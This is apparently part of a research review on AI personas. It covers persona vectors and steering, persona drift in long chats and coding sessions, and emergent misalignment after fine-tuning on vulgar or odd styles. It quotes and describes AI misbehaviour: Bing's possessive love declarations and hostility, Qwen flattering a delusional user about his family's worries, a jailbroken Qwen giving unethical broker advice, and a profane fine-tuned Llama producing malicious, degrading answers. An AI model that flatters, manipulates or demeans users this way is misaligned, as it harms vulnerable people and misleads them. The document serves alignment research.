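To build a vector for "evil", researchers write five instructions that ask for evil answers and five that ask for the opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer might advise keeping the money and returning the wallet empty. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 and discards those that don't show the intended character or don't make sense. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

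persona vector = h̄(answers with the trait) − h̄(answers without it)

The questions are the same on both sides, so what they are about largely cancels out and the trait remains.

Persona vectors can be used for steering, but Chen and colleagues also proposed using them to examine training data. If the answers in a data set lie further along the "evil" direction than the model's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning on them should make the model more evil. Chen and colleagues report that such comparisons can indicate before training which data will shift a trait, and that the vectors can detect the shift afterward. This matters because a data set that looks harmless to a reader can still change a model's character.

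Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, attempt a related forecast without using activations. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and then measured how often the trait appeared on other subjects, such as home repairs. The two rates follow a straight line once each has been converted with Φ⁻¹, the function that turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

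Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice 54% of the time. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models, it explained at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice.

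This forecast only works once the model has been fine-tuned, so it can't replace checking the data beforehand. But it does show that a trained-in trait spreads according to a rule, and any method based on activations would have to match that rule.

### Which traits a model can be steered into

Chen and colleagues demonstrated their method on a handful of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extended it to 53 traits in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if its score starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if its score starts low and stays low, or if the researchers can't build a usable vector for it.

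Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and one intractable, while gpt-oss had 29 natural, 18 steerable and five intractable. gpt-oss refused to write the examples for evil, so there was nothing to average. Steering had its largest effects on traits that developers train against, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. The natural traits were mostly those of a good assistant. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked which of the 17 traits concerning a clinician's manner were desirable, and these judgements matched the split between natural and other traits in 16 cases.

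Natural traits hardly move, partly because of how Zeng and colleagues define them, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain only 10 points. They also used gpt-oss to grade its own answers. They compared it with another judge on a third model, and the two gave similar curves, but only for three traits.

The results for pairs of traits are harder to explain by definitions. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen toward two of the 19 general personality traits at once, for all 171 possible pairs. Two steerable traits sometimes weakened each other so much that neither showed in Qwen's responses. This never happened when one of the two was a natural trait. An operator who adds two steering vectors to make a chatbot both sarcastic and sombre may therefore get neither trait.

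### Is one direction enough?

All these methods assume that a single vector can represent a persona. Lu and colleagues call this assumption "likely flawed" for the assistant persona, and other studies give reasons to agree.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training, yet they could steer the finished chatbot toward the same traits. Quite different vectors for a trait such as "evil" can therefore work, as long as they share enough of whatever the model uses. The result also supports the persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues,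 in which post-training selects among characters that a model already has.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that, in three families of chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about a speaker's persona was spread over about ten directions, and the overall cosine between activations didn't reveal it. The study read activations but didn't steer the models, so it doesn't show how much of this information affects what they write.

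Yoo and colleagues found that the assistant's direction also depends on the language. They constructed the axis in 31 languages, and its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.89, so noise explains little of the gap. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes further from the English one, and the model's default state in those languages tended to be closer to the role-playing end. Chinese was an exception. Its axis differed more from the English one than that of any other widely used language, but its default state was the closest to the English assistant end. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no person checked them, so poor translations may account for part of the pattern in rarer languages.

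The choice of axis made little difference. When Yoo and colleagues steered models away from the assistant persona, using a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than using the English axis. Thresholds are more sensitive to language. Lu and colleagues used English text to set a limit for activation capping, a method of holding a model near its default persona. By that limit, the ordinary assistant counted as having strayed in all 30 other languages.

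### Whether an assigned persona replaces the assistant

A model playing a pirate might have replaced the assistant persona, or it might have kept that persona and added a pirate's manner. Its position on an axis can't distinguish these cases, because that position is an average over many things. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) decomposed activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from about 65,000. Each direction, called a feature, tends to have a recognisable meaning.

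Researchers compared Gemma 3 4B in three situations: answering as itself, playing an assigned persona (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and writing a story with characters in it. At the middle layer they studied, the default assistant shared 44 features with the assigned personas but only seven with the stories. The personas kept a core of assistant features, and later layers added more of each persona's own style and subject matter. The characters in the stories lacked this core. By strengthening certain features during a role-play, the researchers could also bring back the assistant, which then began to comment on how it would play the part.

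This fits G.'s finding that Llama seems to play its other characters from the default persona. It also helps explain Sturgeon and colleagues' observation that a model can answer every identity question as Darwin without changing how it separates true from false. The evidence for the core is limited in places, since only two of the features that bring out the assistant passed the filters at the latest layer.

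Danilov and colleagues also found features that are active when a model is immersed in a role or story and mostly inactive when it answers as the assistant. These features sometimes became active without any role-play instruction when a user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant then became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so gradually over several turns.

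## How the persona shifts in long conversations without an attack

A chatbot can also leave its persona when nobody has planned an attack. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in February 2023 that it loved him. Microsoft attributed much of this behavior to long conversations. Later experiments suggest that the subject of a conversation matters more than its length, at least for the default persona.

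### Bing and "Sydney"

The new chatbot called itself Bing and sometimes Sydney, its developers' code name for it (Fortune, 2023). Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the dark side of its personality. Fortune described its replies as going from cordial to mistrustful and then to declarations of love. It told Roose, who is married, "You're not in love, because you're not with me", as quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. It also said "I want to be alive", according to the book-subscription company Next Big Idea Club.

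With other users, Bing acted aggrieved. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022, and when he disagreed, it called him rude and added, "I have been a good chatbot." It told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Washington Post, cited in Prakash, 2023). When the Associated Press asked about its behaviour, Bing complained that it was "unfair and inaccurate" to portray it as insulting (quoted in Willison, 2023).

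Microsoft addressed the problem on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It wrote that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to match the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". (Two years later, xAI mistakenly revived instructions for Grok to match users' tone.) Microsoft thought the unintended style took a lot of prompting to produce and that most users would never see it.

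Two days later Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* dates the change to 17 February. After five turns, the user had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft said this would affect few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limit to six turns and said it planned to raise it further.

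Neither February post gives the rate of bad replies at different conversation lengths, so they don't show that length was the cause. Roose's conversation was very long, but he had also asked the chatbot to describe its dark side, and he admitted pushing it out of its comfort zone. The quarrel about the year began with a factual error, which can happen in the first reply.

### Four subjects, fifteen turns

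To compare subjects over the same number of turns, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in which one language model played the user and another answered as itself. The conversations covered programming, writing, therapy-like talk about personal troubles, and philosophy about AI. For each subject, they wrote five user characters with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered without a system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user, to reduce the risk that one model's habits would skew the results. A person read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

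The researchers then tracked where each reply lay on the Assistant Axis. In programming and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well toward the role-playing end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, although nobody had asked the models to take on another persona.

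In Anthropic's summary of the work, these conversations caused the models to "steadily drift" away. The phrase describes the average of 100 conversations, and an average can fall smoothly even if each conversation drops suddenly at a different turn. The averaged curves alone therefore don't show whether the drift builds up gradually within a conversation.

### Does the movement accumulate?

There are two simple ways in which a conversation could move a model. Let pₜ be the model's position on the axis at turn t and mₜ the user's latest message. If movement accumulates, each message pushes the model a little further from where it was:

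pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + g(mₜ) + noise

If only the latest message matters, the model's earlier position drops out:

pₜ = f(mₜ) + noise

In the first case, the message should predict the change since the last reply. In the second, it should predict the position itself.

Lu and colleagues tested both predictions on about 15,000 user messages. They fitted a regression on an embedding of each message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position but only 10% of the variation in the change in position. A model's position thus depended much more on the user's latest message than would be expected from a slow build-up.

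The 10% is about what one would expect under the second formula, because the change in position depends on the previous message as well as the latest one and includes the noise of two replies. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position. If successive messages were unrelated, it would explain about 33% of the variation in the change. If their effects had a correlation of 0.55, which is plausible for a conversation that stays on one subject, it would explain about 10%.

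The messages that kept models near the default asked for something limited, such as a checklist, an explanation of a technical point, practical advice or an edit to a draft. Messages of four other kinds moved them away:

- pressure to reflect on their own workings ("You're still hedging")
- demands to describe what it is like to be them
- requests to write in a particular author's voice
- disclosures of emotional distress

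The regression doesn't rule out accumulation, because the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation. A late message such as "You're still hedging" responds to previous turns, so some of the effect attributed to it may come from those turns. A cleaner test would be to send the same late message in a fresh chat and compare the two replies.

One of Lu and colleagues' example conversations suggests that earlier turns have some effect on the persona. The conversation began with an attack that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and Qwen at first gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the assistant persona, while requests for explanations moved it back. Several of these requests largely restored the default persona, returning Qwen's position to the assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen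 refused in half of the repeated runs, whereas before it had complied consistently.

If the model behind Bing worked the same way, Microsoft's cap would have helped mainly by ending conversations before they became personal, but a user who brought up the "shadow self" in the first message could still have had four more turns.

### Conversations that turn mystical

In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, a simulated user talks to Qwen 3 32B about AI consciousness and comes to believe that he is developing a new theory of it. Qwen is cautious at first and writes that it isn't aware in the way he is, but also that it is "not just pattern matching". He insists he can feel that something else is happening. By the time he mentions that his family is worried about him, Qwen has moved far from the assistant end of the axis, and it answers, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching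 the edges of something real". When he brings up his family again, it tells him that he is "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Qwen's self-description and its care for the user both failed in this conversation. Lu and colleagues read its replies as flattery of the user's beliefs rather than a considered view of whether an AI could have experiences, though they don't think a chatbot should flatly deny the possibility. The same thing happened with affection when Llama 3.3 70B talked with a lonely simulated user. It began with a standard statement about its purpose as an assistant and ended up, in Anthropic's description, as a romantic companion, much as Bing had with Roose.

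Part of the mystical manner comes from the users. The messages that moved the models away from the assistant persona included a demand to say "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out" and a request for prose that "hints at spiritualism". A reply in the style of a help desk would not have given either user what they wanted.

However, the models also seem predisposed to this manner. Steering Llama and Gemma strongly away from the assistant persona was enough to bring it out, and in Danilov and colleagues' tests, smaller models from the same two families became theatrical when a user merely expressed strong emotion. In a long conversation about machine consciousness, both causes push the model toward this manner, and it is impossible to tell from the transcript how much each contributes.

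These examples show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Lu and colleagues chose their case studies to illustrate drift, and either played the users themselves or had a model play them. None of the three models was a frontier model when the paper came out in January 2026, and none reasoned at length before answering (the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode).

### Programming sessions that last for hours

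Fifteen turns is a short conversation for people who program with AI. Ding and colleagues' benchmark, ContextEcho, uses 57 real sessions from 29 people who worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. In these programs, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code for long stretches on its own. Most sessions were software projects, and a few were research or manuscript writing. The shortest had 28 user messages and the longest had 2,484.

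The widest comparison of models rests on just one of these sessions, with 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps by the agent. At 12 points along it, Ding and colleagues asked 23 models from ten organisations about themselves as programmers, for example which language they liked best. The drift gap, which is how much less assistant-like the answers were than after filler text, reached at least 0.30 points on the 0-to-3 scale for 17 of the 23 models. One of the 17, Kimi K2.6, was tested at a single point. These seven show the range among the others:

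| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor its ability to reason before answering predicted whether it would drift. Ding and colleagues call the near-zero gap of Opus 4.1 the most pressing open question in their data. The scores partly explain this gap, because Opus 4.1 was already stating preferences after the filler and could not become much less guarded. Llama gave guarded, assistant-like answers with or without the session.

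The evidence from all 57 sessions is weaker than the single-session result suggests. Ding and colleagues ran these sessions mainly on Claude Sonnet 5 and found an average gap of only 0.165 points. When five judge models scored the answers, the average ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so even whether Sonnet 5 had drifted depended on the judge. All five judges' scores showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The open-weight Qwen 3 32B had a gap of 0.469, and its gap was positive in all 57 sessions.

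A later test of models current in September 2026 gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The gap for Opus 4.8 had been only 0.04, so a result for one version of a model is a poor guide to the next.

### An early shift in manner

The gap was already there at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and it shrank slightly, by 0.04 points, between the first and last thirds of a session. This suggests that drift did not build up slowly, since the gap should then have widened.

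To find out when the shift began, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at closer intervals near the start of the long session. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 never shifted clearly. Each measurement used 25 answers, so these values are rough (Sonnet 4.5's could plausibly lie between 0.28 and 1.08), but a shift that appears within 25 steps can't be the result of hours of work.

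Summarising the session didn't undo the shift either. When a coding agent's context fills up, its software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for a negligible change.

The result fits their finding that text from shuffled or unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the model's own session did. If any real working session is enough to change a model's manner, a summary of one, followed by more work, would be too. Microsoft's remedy, by contrast, cleared the context completely.

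With the same model answering, sessions recorded in Claude Code produced roughly twice as much drift as those from Codex CLI. Ding and colleagues treat this as a correlation, because the two groups of sessions differ in other ways. Models may be copying the style of earlier replies in their context. In the comparison of 23 models, each model read a transcript in which Claude's replies were presented as its own. The Claude models may have been continuing in a familiar style, while the others imitated an unfamiliar one. Nobody has yet tested all 23 models on their own sessions.

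The shift was mostly in manner. Across six drifting models from different companies, the average gap was 0.61 for questions about programming and 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you a person?". The models still identified themselves as AI systems but talked more like a colleague with opinions. They did not make more mistakes on simple facts, such as the capital of France.

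Even a change in a chatbot's manner can cause problems for software that relies on its output. When the researchers asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction, the median reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long as it was after filler, depending on the model and session. Newer models often handled strict formats well, and a short reminder that they were AI assistants returned most models' answers to their usual manner.

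These results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed close to the default when they talked about programming. Both studies tested Qwen 3 32B, which was steady in Lu and colleagues' study but drifted in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions. One difference is that Lu and colleagues measured Qwen while it was answering questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask it something personal. The regression showed that requests for limited tasks keep a model near the assistant persona, so a change may only appear when someone asks the model what it likes.

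The two studies may also measure different things. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end of the axis after a session, at one layer and at several strengths. The position on the axis recovered, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like (by 0.24 points). They didn't check whether the text remained fluent, and steering at other layers might have worked better. Still, a model can evidently be near the assistant end of the axis without sounding like the assistant in conversation.

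### Why assigned personas fade more gradually

Other studies do find that a persona weakens as a conversation goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2024) examined personas assigned by a system prompt. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, models kept to these personas significantly less well after a few turns because their attention to the system prompt declined. Ding and colleagues cite *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2026), on role-play in extended interactions, among the work showing that personas can become unstable over many turns. In *Stable Personas*, observers rated strongly marked assigned personas much weaker at turn 18 than at turn 6.

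The system prompt might lose its influence in a long conversation because it competes for the model's attention with more and more text. A 200-token prompt makes up 10% of the context once the conversation has added 1,800 tokens, and 0.5% once it has added 39,800. Any decline in influence will follow a different curve, because models don't spread their attention evenly over the context.

A default persona is much less exposed to this effect, because post-training has built it into the model's weights. A chatbot that loses an assigned role also tends to return to the default. If a chatbot has instructions to talk like a pirate and sounds like an ordinary assistant after 20 turns, the change counts as a loss in a study of assigned personas but as movement toward the default on the Assistant Axis. For example, Qwen returned from inside broker to assistant, which an operator who wanted the broker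 for a training game would have called drift.

Ding and colleagues' comparison with filler also cancels out any gradual effect of length alone. In most of their tests, the models read only a fixed window of about 30,000 characters at each checkpoint, which could hide a build-up over a whole session. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with complete sessions and found a change of 0.01 points from beginning to end. The margin of error ran from −0.17 to +0.18, so a slow drift about as large as Sonnet 5's average gap is still possible.

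Some of the remaining disagreement comes from when the studies took their measurements. The persona loss that Li and colleagues found within a few turns is compatible with the shift that three of the four Claude models showed within 25 steps. The shift will appear to grow in an experiment that covers only the first few turns, but will appear flat if the first measurement comes a tenth of the way through a session of hundreds of messages.

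## What training toward vulgar, sarcastic or unfiltered styles does

Unlike a long conversation, fine-tuning changes a model lastingly. A developer who trains a chatbot to swear or sneer may want to change only its style, but a few small experiments, most from 2025, suggest that such training can also shift the model's values somewhat. They also suggest that automatic scoring can exaggerate the shift.

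### Two thousand factual answers with swearing

The most direct test is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), by a researcher who writes as megasilverfist. Other researchers had first produced emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour, by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The new experiment kept the content harmless and made only the style offensive.

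The researcher had Llama 3.1 8B write about random Wikipedia topics. Another model was instructed to rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but leave the facts and advice unchanged. It often made other changes too, so two models checked each rewrite and rejected any that contained insults to the reader, contempt for a people or place, or added speculation. About 2,000 rewrites passed both checks. The researcher read 30 of them and found them satisfactory.

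The researcher then trained one copy of Llama on the profane answers and a control copy on the plain ones. The control's data also included answers whose rewrites had failed the checks, but the researcher doesn't think this matters. Both copies answered open-ended questions from the insecure-code study, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fit human values.

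The researcher read the profane model's 75 lowest-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish without malice. Family members spot-checked ten of these verdicts. Most of the other answers were merely crude, odd or muddled. The control model gave no malicious answers. The malicious share of all the profane model's answers is presumably lower than 10 in 75, since these were its worst-rated.

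The score grouped very different answers together. Three answers all scored 0, though only the last is alarming. When a user said he was bored, the model swore at him and asked whether the trouble was his job or his relationship, so that it could help. When offered one wish, it asked in one run for the FBI's file on the rock band The Doors. In another run, it asked for help tracking down a woman who had left, and described her in degrading sexual terms.

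The model's expressed values also changed in ways that weren't malicious. In the role of world ruler, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. Commercial assistants rarely take such positions, but the model justified them by their benefits to people. The researcher's main conclusion was that all the answers were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot".

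### Why the automatic judge overstated the harm

The judge's instructions came from the insecure-code study. They open with the concern that the model "might be harmful for humans", require a single number, and emphasize that no harmful case should be missed. They don't define harm, so a judge can count rudeness as harm. Judge models have probably also learned to avoid swearing. The researcher found that when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 wouldn't swear unless the prompt told them to.

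The model gave a bored user a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault, and the first judge scored it 10 out of 100. The researcher switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable if the underlying message was helpful and harmless. This reduced the bias, but generally gruff or sassy answers still lost points.

A control group doesn't solve this problem. Let m be the true share of malicious answers and b the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts as misaligned. Then

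measured rate = m + (1 − m) · b.

If m were 2% and b were 10%, the measured rate would be 11.8%, almost six times the true rate. In most experiments, the same error affects the control, so subtracting the control's rate removes much of it. Here the control model doesn't swear, so its b is close to zero and subtracting its rate leaves nearly all of the error in place.

The size of this bias across judges is unknown. *megasilverfist's Shortform* (2025) describes a plan to have several judges score the same content in different styles and to compare their scores with human ratings. Until someone does this, people have to read a vulgar model's answers to tell how much of its low score is due to what it proposes and how much to its language.

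### Toilet humour and unpopular taste

Two other experiments from 2025 used harmless but odd training data. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-4.1 model, on 200 correct answers with a scatological theme. For example, the assistant recommends manure when asked how a farmer might improve crop yield. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the data, and a separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in it.

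The fine-tuned model then answered the eight questions of the insecure-code study 200 times each. Most answers were harmless, but a few were harmful in ways that went beyond talk of excrement. These included a wish to hack into government systems and encouragement to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. A control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same questions, gave fewer such answers. Bostock published plots but no percentages.

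*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) started from the observation that models made misaligned by other data, such as medical disinformation, tended to like unpopular music, art and architecture. Woodruff then trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences when asked open questions about taste. The trained model gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original emergent misalignment study. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular preferences caused misalignment even when the training answers stated them mildly and explained them at length. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B.

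In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) call for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI. They repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, collecting 1,200 answers from each model and counting only the coherent ones.

| Training data | Model | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 factual answers with swearing | Llama 3.1 8B | Plain answers | 10 of the 75 lowest-rated answers malicious, none in the control |
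| 200 scatological answers | GPT-4.1 nano | Ordinary answers | Rare harmful answers, more than in the control |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4.1 | Popular tastes | 15.9% misaligned, notably less in the control |
| 5,000 unpopular tastes (replication) | Llama 3.1 8B | None reported | 5.88% misaligned |
| 200 scatological answers (replication) | Llama 3.1 8B | None reported | 4.52% misaligned |

The replication makes it unlikely that the original results were flukes, but its percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest, because they depend on the judge and the cutoff. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score the aesthetic model's answers instead of GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. Keeping GPT-4o mini but counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 3.72% to 9.62%. Judge models tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly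 30. The 5.88% in the table comes from averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible score, so whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned makes almost no difference to it.

Part of each rate may also come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the content about taste or excrement. Owain Evans noted in a comment on Bostock's post that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. If that holds for Llama, the odd content accounts for about three to five percentage points in the replication. The training also left 282 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers too incoherent to count.

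The eight-question score can miss changes as well as exaggerate them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and compared this score with a test of eight separate behaviours. Models trained on one data set averaged 0% on the eight questions, although the training had clearly increased discrimination, so a vulgar model with a good score might still have changed in some other respect. The two most recently released models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed least. Qwen's result may be an artefact, because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The experiments on swearing, excrement and taste all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might react less.

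These experiments also changed different things. Woodruff's data changed what the model claims to like, and Bostock's changed what it talks about. Only the profanity data kept the content and changed the style, so that experiment bears most directly on whether a model's manner can change without its values changing. However, one person judged its results mostly by hand.

### A sarcastic assistant that still refuses

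The sarcastic Llama that Maiya and colleagues trained looks like a counterexample, because it mocked a user who wanted steroids but still declined to help. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the model ridiculed his research and pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people get vaccinated. It also called itself "just a language model". Its tone was rude, but its self-description, factual claims and refusal were those of an ordinary assistant.

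Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change in manner rather than content, but they don't test it systematically. None of their experiments measures how often the model helps with harmful requests. They ran general benchmarks, including a truthfulness test, only on the loving persona, the malicious persona and the one devoted to human flourishing. The evidence that the sarcastic model kept its values therefore consists of a few chosen replies.

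The sarcastic persona's training data is a reason to expect better results than in the profanity experiment. Maiya and colleagues briefly describe the persona as "a witty, sarcastic assistant" that, among other things, "deflects bad questions", so the data presented sarcasm as the manner of an assistant with standards. The swearing answers only stated facts about Wikipedia topics, so the model saw no example of how a foul-mouthed speaker would handle a harmful request. Giving the sarcastic and the profane Llama the same harmful requests would show whether this difference matters.

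### Edgy modes in commercial products

Some companies also offer such styles as options. xAI has offered an "unhinged" mode for Grok, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose among preset personalities, which have included a cynical one. Because users can switch these styles on and off, the companies most likely set them through instructions, though they may also have trained the models to follow such instructions well.

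In June 2025, Musk asked for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. A model trained on such material learns what to assert as true, not just how to phrase it, so the profanity experiment is a poor guide to the effects. Woodruff's result, in which the unpopularity of the opinions mattered, may be a better guide. But Woodruff used opinions about music and buildings, and it isn't public which replies to Musk, if any, xAI trained on.

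According to the profanity post, models that are only prompted to swear, with no fine-tuning, also give misaligned answers. The post gives no figures for this, and an automatic judge would penalise these answers for their language too. A simple test would be to send the same harmful requests to one model's default and edgy modes and publish how often each complies. Neither xAI nor OpenAI appears to have done this, so outsiders can't tell whether an unhinged mode is just ruder or also less safe.

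### A kind of speaker, or safety training that wears off?

There are two main explanations for why training on a harmless style could make a model give harmful answers. One is that the model infers from the training data what kind of speaker it is supposed to be. The other is that any unusual fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

The inference explanation follows from the persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 98.9% of its weight to a polite assistant, 1% to a harmless person who swears and 0.1% to a malicious person who swears. Two thousand profane answers practically rule out the polite assistant. If both swearing characters were equally likely to have written these answers, the ratio between them stays the same:

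P(malicious | data) / P(harmless | data) = P(malicious) / P(harmless) = 0.1

The malicious speaker then has about 9% of the weight. The real share would be lower, because accurate, helpful answers should count somewhat against him. On this picture, training data can produce some malice without containing any, as long as it excludes the one character that was reliably safe. The model would then be vulgar and mostly harmless but occasionally vicious, which is roughly what happened in the profanity experiment. Examples of a sarcastic assistant refusing bad requests would add a safer character to the list.

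Some evidence favours the wearing-off explanation. Evans noted that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause a little misalignment. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that mixing general web text into fine-tuning often made pornographic words more likely, and tentatively suggests that earlier training had suppressed these words and further training brought them back. That would explain why the words returned, but not necessarily why bad values would.

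Training on plain answers and popular tastes had less effect, which is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning causes the same damage. But these controls don't fully match the other data, because ordinary answers also change a model less. When training began, the average loss on Bostock's scatological answers was about 6, compared with 3 for the control, and both fell to about 1. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training answer. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to 5%. The scatological model therefore had to change more, and the larger change might have caused the damage.

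One reader of the post accidentally tested this by rewriting the same answers in mystical language, in which excrement on a pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". These answers were even less like the model's usual output, with a starting loss of about 7, yet training on them caused less misalignment. So the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, although this was one informal run.

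Loss of safety training also doesn't easily explain the effect of prompts, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. If telling a model to swear makes it nastier, the safety training must still be there and the model must be adopting a different persona. The kind of harm also suggests a change of persona. The profane model's bad answers sounded like an unpleasant man, whereas models trained on insecure code tend to sound like cartoon villains. If loss of safety training were the only cause, both should fail in similar ways. However, the researcher who noticed the difference knew the hypothesis while reading the answers, which may have influenced that judgment.

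Results from training models on insecure code give further support, if they carry over to style. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect appears even in models that haven't yet been trained on human preferences, the stage that usually supplies much of a chatbot's safety training. Evans also reported that the affected models voice harmful views while still refusing harmful requests. A general weakening of safety training would probably weaken those refusals too.

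Changed self-descriptions may also help transmit the misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular tastes and then answered questions about itself. Fine-tuning the original GPT-4.1 on these answers made it slightly more misaligned than the model that wrote them, mainly in tasks where it acts and less in what it says. Self-descriptions from the unmodified model had no such effect. The paper acknowledges that the cause could instead be subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through seemingly unrelated data.

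A more modest explanation is that fine-tuning only makes swear words more likely, and that a sentence containing one tends to turn nasty. In September 2025, megasilverfist planned to test this by having the original Llama continue the profane model's answers from the first swear word. If the original Llama became just as nasty, the training would have changed little beyond vocabulary. The inference explanation could also account for that result, because a swear word is evidence about the speaker.

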